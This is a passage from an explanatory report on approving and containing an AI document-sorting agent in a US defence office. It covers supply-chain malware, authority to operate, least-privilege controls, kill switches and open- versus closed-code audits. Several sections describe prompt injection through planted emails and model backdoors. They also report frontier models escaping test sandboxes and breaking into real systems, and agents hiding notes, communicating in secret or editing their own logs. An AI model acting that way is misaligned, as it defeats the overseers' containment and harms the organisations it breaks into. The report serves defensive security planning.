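The LiteLLM and ClawHub cases show how long such a delay would need to be if the office relied on the store to remove the malicious component.

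| Component | Published | Public warning | Removed or blocked | Delay needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious LiteLLM versions | 24 March | 24 March | 2 hours 32 minutes after upload | A few hours |
| Main wave of ClawHub skills | 31 January | 1 February | Mostly by 3 February | About 3 days |
| First malicious ClawHub skill | 27 January | 1 February | Probably by 3 February | About a week |
| ClawHub skill with 22 MB of padding | By March | March | After mid-May | More than 6 weeks |

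A three-day delay would easily have avoided LiteLLM and only just avoided most of the January skills. It would have been too short for the first of those skills, which the office could have installed on 30 January, two days before Koi's disclosure. A two-week delay would have avoided all of these. No reasonable delay would have avoided the padded skill, but the office could have avoided it by checking public warnings, since JFrog had disclosed it in March.

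Waiting to install new versions also works partly because other people install them sooner. FutureSearch noticed the LiteLLM malware because one of its computers installed the new version almost immediately. If everyone waited three days, such malware might be discovered three days later. Researchers do scan new packages on PyPI without waiting for victims, so a delay would still help, but less against malware that the scanners miss.

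Waiting to install updates leaves known flaws open for longer. Between 31 January and 15 April, OpenClaw published an average of about six security advisories a day. If each fix came out on the same day as its advisory, an office that always waited three days would have had about 19 publicly known flaws unfixed at any time, and one that waited two weeks would have had about 88. Many of these would have been in parts of OpenClaw that the office doesn't use.

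The office therefore needs separate review schedules for ordinary updates and urgent fixes. Ordinary updates can wait two weeks, because the office gains little from having new features early. Urgent fixes should go through a shorter review within a day or two. According to PyPI, two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, already exempt security updates from the delay by default.

Isolation helps the office decide which fixes are urgent. An outsider cannot connect to its Gateway from the internet but can email the office a document, so a flaw in the way OpenClaw opens PDFs is urgent. The office can ignore a flaw in a messaging connection it has removed.

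An attacker could exploit the faster route by describing a malicious release as a security fix. Before using that route, the office should confirm that the maintainers have published an advisory somewhere other than the package store, and that the new package matches the public source code. The malicious LiteLLM versions would have failed the second check within minutes. If the release contains only the fix, reviewers may then have just a few changed lines to read. If the maintainers have combined the fix with hundreds of other changes, the office may do better to switch off the affected feature until it has finished a full review.

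## Permission to operate and limits after approval

The document-sorting office's curated repository now holds a model, an agent tool and a skill that have passed review, but the office still can't switch the system on. In the US Defense Department, an official must first accept the risk of running this system on this network. The office may then use the system only for the work the official has permitted.

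### Component, system and use

A component passes review when the reviewers find nothing in it they consider unacceptable, but passing does not give anyone permission to run it. According to DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), a security guide from the Pentagon's IT agency, department policy is to assess IT products but not to authorise them. The guide also warns that publishing recommended security settings for a product does not mean approving it.

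An authority to operate is an authorising official's formal decision to accept the risk of running a whole system. The official has to consider the weights, tool, skill, settings, network and data together, because the risk depends on the combination. EdgeRunner says that the US Navy has given its platform an authority to operate. If the office bought that platform, the Navy's evidence could save it some work, but the Navy's decision would still be one official's judgement about the Navy's own data and purposes.

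Security testing alone can't settle whether a particular use is permitted, because that also depends on laws, contracts and policy. Claude was already running on classified networks, as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit, when the Pentagon and Anthropic came into dispute over its use. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any purpose it considered lawful.

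The office could face a smaller version of the same problem if a manager asked its agent, which can read personnel files, to rank staff for promotion. The agent would probably do it, even though its permission to sort documents does not cover ranking people.

### Who accepts the risk

The Pentagon approves cloud services in two steps. DISA first assesses whether a service is secure enough to hold defence data and, if so, grants a provisional authorisation. The customer's authorising official then decides whether to accept the risk for specific information and a specific use. A provisional authorisation covers one service, not everything its provider sells. DISA can revoke it, and a service that runs on another company's cloud may lose its authorisation if that cloud loses its own.

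The office would probably skip DISA's step, because the guide's definition of cloud computing excludes dedicated hardware that an organisation assembles for its own use. It would still need an authority to operate. AI.mil, a Pentagon website, lists "Who is the Authorizing Official" among the questions teams should ask before deploying AI. The office should identify this person early, because they decide how much evidence is enough.

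The evidence comes from the reviews: the bill of materials, the hashes and signatures, the scan results, the source review and the red team's records. An official is unlikely to read all of it, so a short, frank list of the remaining risks is more useful. The office's list should include the possibility of a backdoor in the weights, because no available test can rule one out. The official can accept that risk only by relying on limits to what the agent can do.

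### What the impact levels mean

The Pentagon assigns each cloud system an impact level based on how sensitive its information is and how much harm would follow if someone leaked it, altered it or made it unavailable. The mission's authorising official chooses the level. The definitions below come mainly from DISA, and the extra detail on level 5 comes from STIG Viewer's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2024).

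| Impact level | Information the system may hold |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public information, and some unclassified information that needs little protection |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which agencies must or may protect by law or policy |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs stronger protection, and national security systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret |
| 7 | The most highly classified information |

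Breaking Defense calls level 7 a "semi-official term". DISA's guide does not define it and refers customers to the intelligence agencies for cloud services above Secret. The eight companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements have clearance for levels 6 and 7. Versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok have cleared level 5 for GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI portal.

An impact level describes how well the system around a model must protect information, though people can easily misread it as a rating of the model. It does not measure how often the model misfiles a contract or follows a planted instruction. A level 6 network keeps most outsiders away from secret documents, but if one of those documents contains an attack, the access controls have already let it in and the agent will read it.

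### Accelerated Mission Software

The Pentagon is trying to make approval faster while still requiring evidence. In September 2025, it announced a five-phase risk management system with continuous monitoring (Department of War, 2025). The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a binding instruction for the whole department, came into force on 8 September 2026. Parts of the department can apply for exceptions.

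The instruction requires all software on the department's networks to have machine-readable evidence of what it contains, how it was built and how secure it is. Authorising officials are supposed to accept this evidence from each other instead of repeating the assessment, a practice the Pentagon calls reciprocity.

Departments should consider freely licensed open-source software before they buy a commercial product. They must assess any third-party component's support, source, dependencies, security record, protection against tampering and exposure to foreign influence. For any non-trivial open-source component, they must also check who controls the code, how carefully the maintainers review contributions, and what the licence requires.

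A foundation backs OpenClaw, which should count in its favour in a review because the instruction distinguishes established foundations from individuals and "small, unaudited groups". But the reviewer would also have to assess how well a few maintainers can check hundreds of automated contributions.

The instruction treats AI-written code as "unverified input". It must go through the same or similar review and testing as human-written code, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a security-critical or safety-critical function. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that developers remain fully accountable for the result. Teams must also record which models and versions they used to write or test the software.

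These rules are sensible for the department's own programmers but less suited to imported open-source code. The office can't require OpenClaw's volunteers to have a person approve every change an AI makes. It can only judge the project's review process and then check the code.

### Project Gatekeeper

The Army's Project Gatekeeper, which went live on 23 October 2026, applies the same idea to companies that want to sell software to the Army. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a company submits its code to an Army platform, which runs security checks in a closed-off test area and returns the results almost at once. The authority-to-operate process that Gatekeeper is meant to automate often takes months.

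Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, wants a company to be able to log in, submit its code and get a "green check mark" within minutes. Code that passes moves to a level 5 environment, from which the company can supply it to the Army. For now, companies need a Defense Department access card, but the Army plans to let those without one log in through Login.gov, the government's public sign-in service.

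The Army plans to add frontier AI models in the next quarter, starting with OpenAI's (Harper, 2026, *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper*). Other commercial and open-source providers will probably follow. Chiulli said the Army was still working out what the models should check first, because good tools already exist for much of the work. He also wants companies to bring their own access keys for the AI services, so nobody else can see the logs when their code is scanned.

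Published descriptions of Gatekeeper mention no separate rules for open-source or AI-written code, so both presumably go through the same checks as everything else. Chiulli calls the result a "first initial vetting", which suggests that the check mark is closer to a passed component review than to a full authority to operate. An automated code check cannot determine which documents an office will give the program or who will use it.

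### Whether the new rules cover weights

The AI models added to Gatekeeper will help to check code, but this does not mean that Gatekeeper will check models. The Army has described a process for submitting code, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the process would include searching 1.5 terabytes of model weights for a backdoor.

*Accelerated Mission Software* is less clear about whether it covers model weights. It defines software as programs made up of instructions, together with material such as source code and design details from which someone could produce the program. The definition does not mention weights, which are neither instructions nor source code in the usual sense. A lawyer could argue that they count as "related material", but the document's evidence requirements, such as code analysis and secure builds, would still reveal very little about them.

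Another part of the instruction does cover a model's behaviour. For each "AI-enabled capability", departments must identify the risks of its particular use, set measurable performance targets, test against them before deployment and keep monitoring performance afterwards. The office would therefore have to measure how often its agent misfiles documents. This is useful, but a model with a backdoor that is rarely triggered would still pass the test.

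The required record of models doesn't fill this gap because it covers models used to write or test the software, which may differ from the model that runs inside the finished product. An apparent earlier draft went further by introducing an AI bill of materials covering models and training data, according to Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*. The final text does not use that term.

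The Pentagon's *AI Cybersecurity RM Tailoring Guide* treats the model as part of the system that teams must secure. The new instruction requires departments to follow that guide when they choose AI services for writing their own software. An agency that wants to run an open-weight model should also apply the guide and add its own tests for hijacking and hidden behaviour.

### The case for speed and the case against it

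Slow approval also creates security risks. If an office waited three months for permission to use a version of OpenClaw, more than 500 new security advisories might apply to that version by the time work began, at the rate OpenClaw was publishing them in the spring. Months of paperwork also favour large contractors that can afford to wait. David Wright, an Army software architect, said Gatekeeper would give companies immediate feedback on what to fix without reducing the security requirements.

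Other parts of the Army already report large time savings. Wills (2026), in *ArCTIC platform reduces program authorization time from months to hours*, describes an Army Cyber Command platform meant to cut approval to a couple of hours. This is the Army's own account of its product, but the saving is plausible because a computer can run a vulnerability scan in minutes, and much of a long approval process is spent waiting for people.

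The main danger is that officials will trust checks that are easy to automate too much. For example, OpenClaw's display-name flaw passed the project's automated tests. A better scanner might have caught it, but no scan of the code would show whether a planted email could redirect the office's agent. To find that out, people have to attack the whole system, which takes longer than an automated check.

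Reciprocity can also spread a mistake. Chiulli is discussing reciprocity with the other military departments so that they don't have to build their own versions of Gatekeeper. Suppose each of three departments has a 70 per cent chance of noticing a serious flaw. If they review the software independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3 per cent. If two rely on the third, the chance is 30 per cent. The difference would be smaller if all three used the same scanners, but sharing evidence makes the quality of the original review much more important.

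*Accelerated Mission Software* addresses part of this problem by requiring periodic, independent government security tests even where automation supplies much of the evidence. This division of labour seems right because automation can quickly repeat the checks that suit it, leaving people more time for the rest.

Some critics worry more about how the Pentagon uses AI than about how it tests AI. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Senator Warren's office accuses the department of expanding AI across the military while releasing "no meaningful information" about contractual safeguards against misuse. Faster security checks would not address that complaint, but a bipartisan Senate bill might address some of it. According to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026), the bill would create new reporting requirements, and voluntary guidance for large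 AI contractors, covering commercial models already in use.

### Why approval comes with conditions

Reviewers can't show that an agent will always behave well, so an official has to ask how much damage it could do when it doesn't. That depends on controls that security engineers have used for decades on ordinary programs and on people. Engineers can apply these controls, such as blocking access to a folder, without understanding the model's goals.

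Project Griffin, an Army pilot to build agents that watch for network intrusions and respond to them faster than people can, shows what an agency might require. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology from more than 100 proposals for the pilot, which is worth $2.6 million in total. Wayne Sok, an Army product manager, explained the worry behind the requirements: "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed."

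**Least privilege** means giving a program only the access its task requires. OpenShell, an open-source tool that NVIDIA released in September 2026, lets an operator specify which files, networks, tools, processes and login details an agent may use. The operator can then test whether the limits hold before connecting the agent to a real network. Aviv Nahum, who runs a security company, said that "model alignment is not a substitute for security engineering" (Johnson, 2026, *As AI world debates security, NVIDIA releases open source tools for agents*).

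A tool such as OpenShell enforces limits from outside the model. If the office only writes "never open the Legal folder" in the agent's instructions, a planted email may cause the model to ignore them. A separate program that blocks access to the folder works whatever the model has read. This approach is sound whichever tool the office uses, though NVIDIA has a commercial interest in promoting it, and OpenShell is one more piece of software that the office would have to review.

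**Isolation** limits the damage if those controls fail. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from test environments and broke into real organisations' systems. In October, three US agencies (CISA, the NSA and CAISSI) responded with voluntary guidance on sandboxes. The guidance is meant for companies that test advanced models rather than agencies that adopt them.

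Much of the agencies' advice is still useful to the office. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies want security teams to assess the model, the agent tool, the host computer and the network separately, since each layer can stop or reveal an escape. They also tell testers to look for places where an agent could leave notes for later or communicate in secret. In the office's system, the obvious places are OpenClaw's memory and skill files.

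**Logging** lets people find out what the agent did. Griffin's agents must automatically record every action. The office should store its log on a machine where the agent can only add entries, because an agent that can edit the log can remove the evidence of a mistake. The October guidance also warns against relying only on other AI systems for monitoring. A large AI company may have too much data to follow this advice easily, but the office has only about 4,000 documents a week, so a simple program can compare each move with the rules and a clerk can check a random sample.

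**Human confirmation** works best for a small number of important actions. If a clerk spent 15 seconds confirming each of 4,000 moves a week, this would take almost 17 hours, and the clerk would probably soon start clicking "yes" without looking. Confirming only moves to the shared folder might take a few minutes. CyberScoop reports that *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, the guide that the NSA and its partners released in the spring, leaves the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

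Griffin lets administrators set the confidence threshold the system must meet before it takes a certain kind of action. The office could similarly send a document to a clerk when the agent's confidence is low. It shouldn't rely on this against attacks, though, because a hijacked agent may assign full confidence to putting a secret report in the shared folder.

**A stop control** has to work without relying on the agent to stop itself. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) describes Griffin's planned "master kill switch", which must halt pending autonomous actions at the higher response levels within seconds, and an "undo" function that reverses commands the agents have triggered. The office needs both, because stopping the agent does not return misfiled documents to their place, and moving a document back does not help if someone has already read it.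 These are the Army's requirements for a system still in development, so they do not show that the controls work.

**Renewed review** is necessary because the official accepted the risk of one particular system. New weights can change every decision the agent makes, even if its permissions stay the same. The official can agree in advance to a shorter review for urgent fixes, so that the conditions do not force the office to keep using a version with known flaws.

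### Approval outside the Pentagon

Other governments share much of this engineering advice. The British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand cyber security agencies co-published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (CISA, 2026). The guide tells organisations to expect that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put containment and the ability to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency. It also recommends login details that expire quickly, so that stolen ones soon stop working.

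Allies may share security advice, but one ally's approval of a service does not extend to the others. DISA describes impact levels as purely a US Defense Department scheme, so a level 5 clearance does not permit the UK Ministry of Defence or a NATO headquarters to put its own documents into the same service. They could ask for the test results that supported the clearance, but someone with authority over their information would still have to accept the risk.

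### The office's authorisation

After reading the test results and the list of remaining risks, the office's authorising official could sign a permission like this:

> The document-sorting office may run the Nemotron model, OpenClaw version 2026.7.33 LTS and the office's sorting skill, as identified by the attached hashes, on its isolated network for twelve months. It may use them only to sort incoming documents into the 40 listed folders and to flag urgent ones. The agent may not delete, edit or send documents, run operating-system commands, or change its own instructions or skills, and software outside the model must enforce these limits. A clerk must confirm every move to the shared folder and check 50 other randomly chosen documents each week. The system must record every action on a separate machine, and the duty officer must be able to stop the agent at once and reverse its moves. The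 office must stop the agent and report to me if a restricted document reaches the shared folder without a clerk's confirmation, or if the system tries to contact an outside address. Any change to the weights, software, skill, settings or purpose requires a new review, except that the security team may install an urgent fix after the shorter review and must tell me the same day. I accept the remaining risk that the model contains hidden behaviour that our tests did not find.

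## Is open code easier to audit than proprietary code?

The document-sorting office read OpenClaw's source code and tested Nemotron's weights without asking permission. It could not have done this with a typical proprietary product, whose owner keeps the code secret and may offer the model only as a remote service. Many people in government conclude that open software is easier to audit. If they are right, an agency choosing between two similar products should learn more about the open one for the same effort.

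### The case for openness

The US Defense Department has argued since at least 2009 that public code lets many people find defects that a smaller team might miss. Linux Magazine's *U.S. Defense Department Promotes Open Source* describes a memo that lists broad peer review first among seven reasons to consider open-source software, and Second Front's *Open Source Software in Government* (2021) quotes this reasoning. The department's open-source FAQ adds that keeping source code secret does little to stop attackers, who can probe a running program or analyse its compiled form, but makes it harder for outsiders to help fix flaws.

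John Weathersby, who ran the Open Source Software Institute, said in Nextgov's *Defense* (2009) that if everyone can review the code, "a malicious hacker must be smarter than all of us". He added that security still depends on the program and on the people who install and maintain it.

*Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, extends the argument to models with downloadable weights. It suggests that such models may have security advantages for defence because the public can inspect, red-team and verify them. An agency can also run them on its own computers without certifying an outside developer, and engineers with the weights can diagnose failures in more detail. The paper predates 2025 and describes its evidence as preliminary.

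It is hard to dispute that a program is easier to audit with its source code than without it. An auditor who has the code can run all the same tests as one who doesn't, and can also read, scan and rebuild the code. But an agency usually has to choose between different programs. Openness helps with that choice only if people can understand what they are allowed to inspect, competent people have inspected it, and the code they inspected is the code that runs. Openness is also less of an advantage if the agency can get access to the closed product's code.

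### Reading code and reading weights

Anyone can inspect OpenClaw's code and GLM-5.2's weights, but not Z.ai's unpublished training data or the closed products that other companies build on open components.

A programmer who reads OpenClaw's code can find a flaw that nobody has triggered, such as the rule that accepted a sender's display name as proof of identity. A reviewer cannot read a model's weights this way, and mostly has to provoke the bad behaviour or use a detector that recognises only certain kinds. For some simple models, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even full access to the weights is not enough to detect bad behaviour. The CSIS paper's case is therefore weakest where it expects open weights to help people detect vulnerabilities "much like with open-source software".

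Access to the weights allows tests that a remote service does not. The office can run as many prompts as its computers can handle without revealing to the developer what it is testing for. It can also probe the model's internal activity, compare the weights with those of a suspected base model, and repeat a test a year later on the same file. The supplier of a remote model can change it between tests, and could send a tester's prompts to a different model from the one ordinary customers use. CSIS notes that the performance of closed models has drifted over time.

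### Whether anyone looks

In his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He was mainly describing how users run into problems and someone recognises the cause. A security flaw may cause no problem until someone attacks it, so people who merely use the program are unlikely to notice it.

The chance of finding a flaw therefore depends heavily on how many people read the code, which an open licence can't guarantee. If each reader has an independent 2 per cent chance of spotting a given flaw, 100 readers have an 87 per cent chance of finding it, but three readers have only a 6 per cent chance.

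Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, is the standard example of a serious mistake that went uncorrected in open code. A computer could send a server a short message, state its length and ask for the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory, including passwords and secret keys. The fix was a simple length check, but the flaw stayed in the public code from March 2012 to April 2014, when a large share of the world's secure websites used OpenSSL and the project had one full-time developer.

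A more recent case shows that an audit can find a flaw without getting it fixed. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that on 21 October 2026, governments and companies around the world took websites offline because of two critical flaws in PHP, an open-source programming language. Nearly 70 per cent of websites use PHP. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) quotes researchers at the security company Wiz as saying that the underlying flaws had been there for decades.

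An outside audit had found one of the two flaws in 2024. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, explains that PHP's security team could not agree on a fix because each option risked breaking other software or slowing it down. Nobody had yet shown that an attacker could use the flaw to run code, and few people knew that part of PHP well enough to repair it. Work on the fix stopped and restarted for months.

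A researcher at the security company Calif reported two flaws in PHP on 11 August 2026, and OpenAI, Wiz and Trail of Bits found them too. In *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability*, Forlini (2026) credits OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a key role. The fact that several teams found the same flaws is good evidence that popular open code now gets serious attention. But in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, Quintin (2026) points out that PHP's maintenance still depends on a few volunteers, and argues that companies should contribute money and people.

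### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of file-compression tools included in many versions of Linux. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), somebody using the name Jia Tan sent Collin a harmless improvement in October 2021, and then several more.

From April 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over the project. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that Tan might take on a bigger role. Many of the complainers' email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, so the attacker probably invented these people to pressure him further.

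Each step towards the backdoor had an innocent explanation. By the end of 2022, Tan could change the code directly. In March 2023, Tan published a first release and arranged to receive the bug reports from Google's fuzzing service. That summer, a contributor called Hans Jansen added a feature that the backdoor would later use, and Tan switched the feature off during fuzzing.

Tan added the main part of the backdoor to the public repository on 23 February 2024, disguised as compressed test files. Developers need damaged and unusual files to test compression software, and a reviewer can't read these files as code. The next day Tan released version 5.6.0. The release archive, which many Linux distributors use to build their packages, included a malicious build script that was not in the repository. The script extracted the hidden code and inserted it into the finished library.

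On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads this library indirectly. The backdoor interfered with how that program checked login keys, which let the attacker run any command on the computer without logging in. It activated only under certain conditions and tried to detect some of the tools that investigators use.

The backdoor also caused errors in a memory-checking tool. Tan published a fake fix and then, on 9 March, a new version with an updated backdoor. Jansen reappeared to ask Debian, a major Linux distribution, to adopt the new version.

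Andres Freund, a software developer, noticed that remote logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processing power. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) describes tracing the delay to XZ and then to the release archive. He published the warning on 29 March, and says he is not a security researcher. By then, Linux distributors had put the backdoored versions mostly into pre-release systems.

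Supporters of open source can reasonably claim this as a success. Freund needed no contract or permission to trace a half-second delay through other people's software, and the backdoor was found within five weeks of its release. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders tampered with the build of a closed network-management product, and a customer discovered the attack about nine months later. But two cases can't show which kind of software is safer, and Freund might never have looked if the backdoor had run faster.

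The discovery also fits Raymond's original idea much better than it fits the idea of an audit, because a user noticed a symptom and worked out the cause. Nobody found the backdoor by reviewing the code before release, although most of it had been in a public repository for a month. An agency that approved XZ because its source was open would have been relying on checks that nobody had done.

### Whether the reviewed code is the code that runs

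Computers usually run a version of a program that a compiler has produced from the source code. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained how an attacker could exploit this in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

The attacker first changes a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would see this change, so the attacker adds a second one that makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a copy of itself. The attacker compiles this version once and then restores the original source. The source of both the compiler and the login program is now clean, but every new compiler built with the altered one will still add the password.

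David Wheeler, a security researcher, later developed a way to detect a corrupted compiler using a second, unrelated one. The reviewer compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been corrupted and always gives the same output for the same input, the final result should match the suspect compiler exactly. To pass this test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers. Outsiders need the compiler's source to run the test, which gives open code an advantage.

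Reproducible builds apply the same principle to ordinary programs. Anyone who starts with the same source, tools and settings should get a byte-for-byte identical file. Developers have to remove anything that varies between builds, such as timestamps or the order in which a computer lists its files. Several people can then build the program separately and compare hashes, so tampering with one build machine will produce a file that doesn't match the rest.

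Reproducible builds alone would not have stopped the XZ attack. The malicious script was in the release archive, so distributors who built from it would all have reproduced the same backdoored library. They would also have had to compare the archive with the public repository, and an extra build script in the archive would not have looked suspicious, because release archives normally contain some. Arch Linux responded to the attack by building XZ straight from the repository.

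Weights are easier to match to their published version than compiled code is, because the office loads the published file directly and only has to check its hash. But outsiders can't repeat the training to check the developer's description of it. With a remote closed model, the customer can't confirm which file produced an answer.

### How governments get access to closed code

Governments can sometimes inspect proprietary code. Britain had one of the most thorough arrangements for doing so, which covered telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in 2010. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed British security clearance, and a board chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre oversaw their work.

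The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* shows how much access to source code can reveal. In 2018, the centre had 38 staff and completed 39 product evaluations. It reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British phone companies, including basic mistakes such as default passwords. Few open-source projects have had so much sustained attention from security-cleared specialists.

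The centre still could not confirm that the source code it was reading produced the programs in British networks. Huawei supplied four products for this check. The centre found build machines that still contained code from earlier builds, tools that could give different results from the same source, and components with the same version number but significant differences. The board said it could give only "limited assurance" about the long-term risk. It also pointed out that a successful match would not have shown that the code was secure or well written.

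The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2021) says that by the end of 2020 Huawei had provided eight product builds that the centre could easily link to their source code, and had dealt with all the vulnerabilities the centre reported that year. But the centre found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software. Source access had helped Britain find and fix individual flaws, but had not corrected the development habits that caused them.

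The arrangement also depended on the supplier and on politics. US sanctions against Huawei forced the centre to move to a new company to keep operating, and a contractual problem limited which products the government could choose to examine. Huawei cooperated because it wanted to sell to British phone networks. The document-sorting office has much less to offer a supplier and would probably have to rely on a larger agency's access.

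Governments can get special access to closed models too. Developers have let CAISI test models with their safeguards switched off, which gives a better measure of what a model can do than testing it behind filters. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, that together could let an attacker take control of a user's session. Skilled testers can therefore learn a great deal without public code, but other agencies can't repeat the tests unless the developer agrees.

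### Attackers can read it too

Publishing source code helps attackers as well as defenders. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, found in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that the two effects cancel out in an idealised case. The Department of Defense (2022) combines open-source software with critical components that it protects in separate modules.

Suppose that after *t* hours of testing and fixing, people find the remaining flaws in a closed program at a rate of about *K*/*t* an hour, where *K* depends on the program. If publishing the code lets everyone find flaws *λ* times as fast, *t* hours of testing find as many flaws as *λt* hours would on the closed program. Someone without the source would then find the remaining flaws at a rate of about *K*/(*λt*). But attackers can also read the source and work *λ* times as fast, so they find flaws at a rate of *λ*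 × *K*/(*λt*) = *K*/*t*, the same as for the closed program.

This assumes that defenders have already tested the code with tools as good as the attackers'. If AI makes attackers ten times as fast after testing ends, they will find flaws ten times as often until the defenders catch up. Something like this seems to have happened with PHP. Wiz says turning the old flaws into a working attack was at the limit of what human researchers could practically do, and that frontier AI models made it much easier.

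Defenders now have good tools as well, but handling the vulnerabilities they find is harder. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in important software in six months, but people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them. AI can write fixes too, but *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) puts the failure rate in the disputed study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet at about half. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AI coding tools also create more review work for maintainers, many of whom lack reliable funding.

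Another difficulty is that open projects often repair flaws in public. Maintainers try to keep a serious flaw secret, or under embargo, until a fix is ready. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues into working attacks before the embargo ends. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses security fixes that developers have added to a project's main code but not to a released version. AI has made these gaps very easy to find. The office uses a long-term-support version of OpenClaw, so its staff should check that each security fix in the main code has reached that version.

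Keeping source code secret also protects closed software less than it once did, because people can analyse compiled programs. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest held by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, seven automated systems found, exploited and repaired flaws in compiled programs without seeing the source. The organisers had written those programs for the contest, so real products would have been harder. In the PHP case, the security company Chainguard released compiled software containing the fix before the official announcement, and the PHP Foundation complained that attackers could study the fix "in binary form". Many software licences forbid customers to analyse programs this way, which may deter honest reviewers but will not stop attackers.

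Companies can also use AI to find flaws in their own closed code. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in Windows and its other products on a single day in October 2026, more than in all of 2020, its previous record year. Microsoft credits language models for the volume. A well-funded company can probably repair flaws faster than a few volunteers can, but its customers have to trust it to look for them and can't scan the source themselves to see what remains.

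AI therefore seems to give open code an advantage where someone has the time and skill to act on the findings, but to make neglected open code more dangerous. It also weakens the protection that secrecy gives closed code against attackers, while customers still cannot see the source. The size of this effect is uncertain because there is less evidence on compiled programs than on source code.

### What the security records show

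Direct comparisons of open and closed software have not settled the question. Coverity, a company that sold code-scanning tools, reported in April 2014 that open-source projects had 0.59 defects per thousand lines of code, against 0.72 for proprietary programs. Its report from the previous year found almost no difference, with 0.69 for open-source projects and 0.68 for proprietary programs. Coverity counted only defects that its own scanner could detect, and only in code whose developers had chosen to use the scanner.

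*Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) compared published flaws in 17 widely used open and closed programs. It found no clear overall difference in how severe the flaws were or how well suppliers fixed them, and the individual supplier's policy seemed to matter more. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), however, found that open-source suppliers released fixes faster. Both studies are old, and neither covers AI models or agents.

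Counts of published flaws are a particularly poor measure. Microsoft's total for October was about 14 times its normal monthly number because the company had searched harder, not because Windows had become less secure. A closed supplier can also fix a flaw without announcing it, while an open project makes the change in public. Linux kernel developers now give an official vulnerability number to almost any bug that might affect security, which makes Linux look worse than a product whose owner is more selective. Popular programs also attract more researchers, and old or large programs have more flaws to find.

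A fairer experiment would vary only the auditors' access to source code. Researchers could plant flaws in several programs and give one group of auditors the source and another only the compiled version, with equal time and the same AI tools. This would measure how much the source helps an audit, but not whether open projects receive more audits in practice.

### Which version of the claim survives

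For ordinary code, openness makes an audit easier to start, repeat and check, but it does not show that anyone has done one. The office can rely on OpenClaw's openness when it plans its own review. When it relies on other people's reviews, the Trail of Bits audit is useful evidence, but the fact that thousands of people could have read the code is not.

Open weights are easier to test than a remote model, and the office can be sure which file it has tested. But they are not much easier to understand, so their advantage for auditing is limited to testing.

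| What the reviewer has | Can read how it works | Can test without the supplier's help | Can confirm what is running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public source code | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a reproducible build |
| Source code under a contract | Yes | Usually not | Only if the supplier's build process allows it |
| Open weights on its own server | Very little | Yes | Yes, with a hash |
| A closed model as a remote service | No | Only within the terms of use | No |

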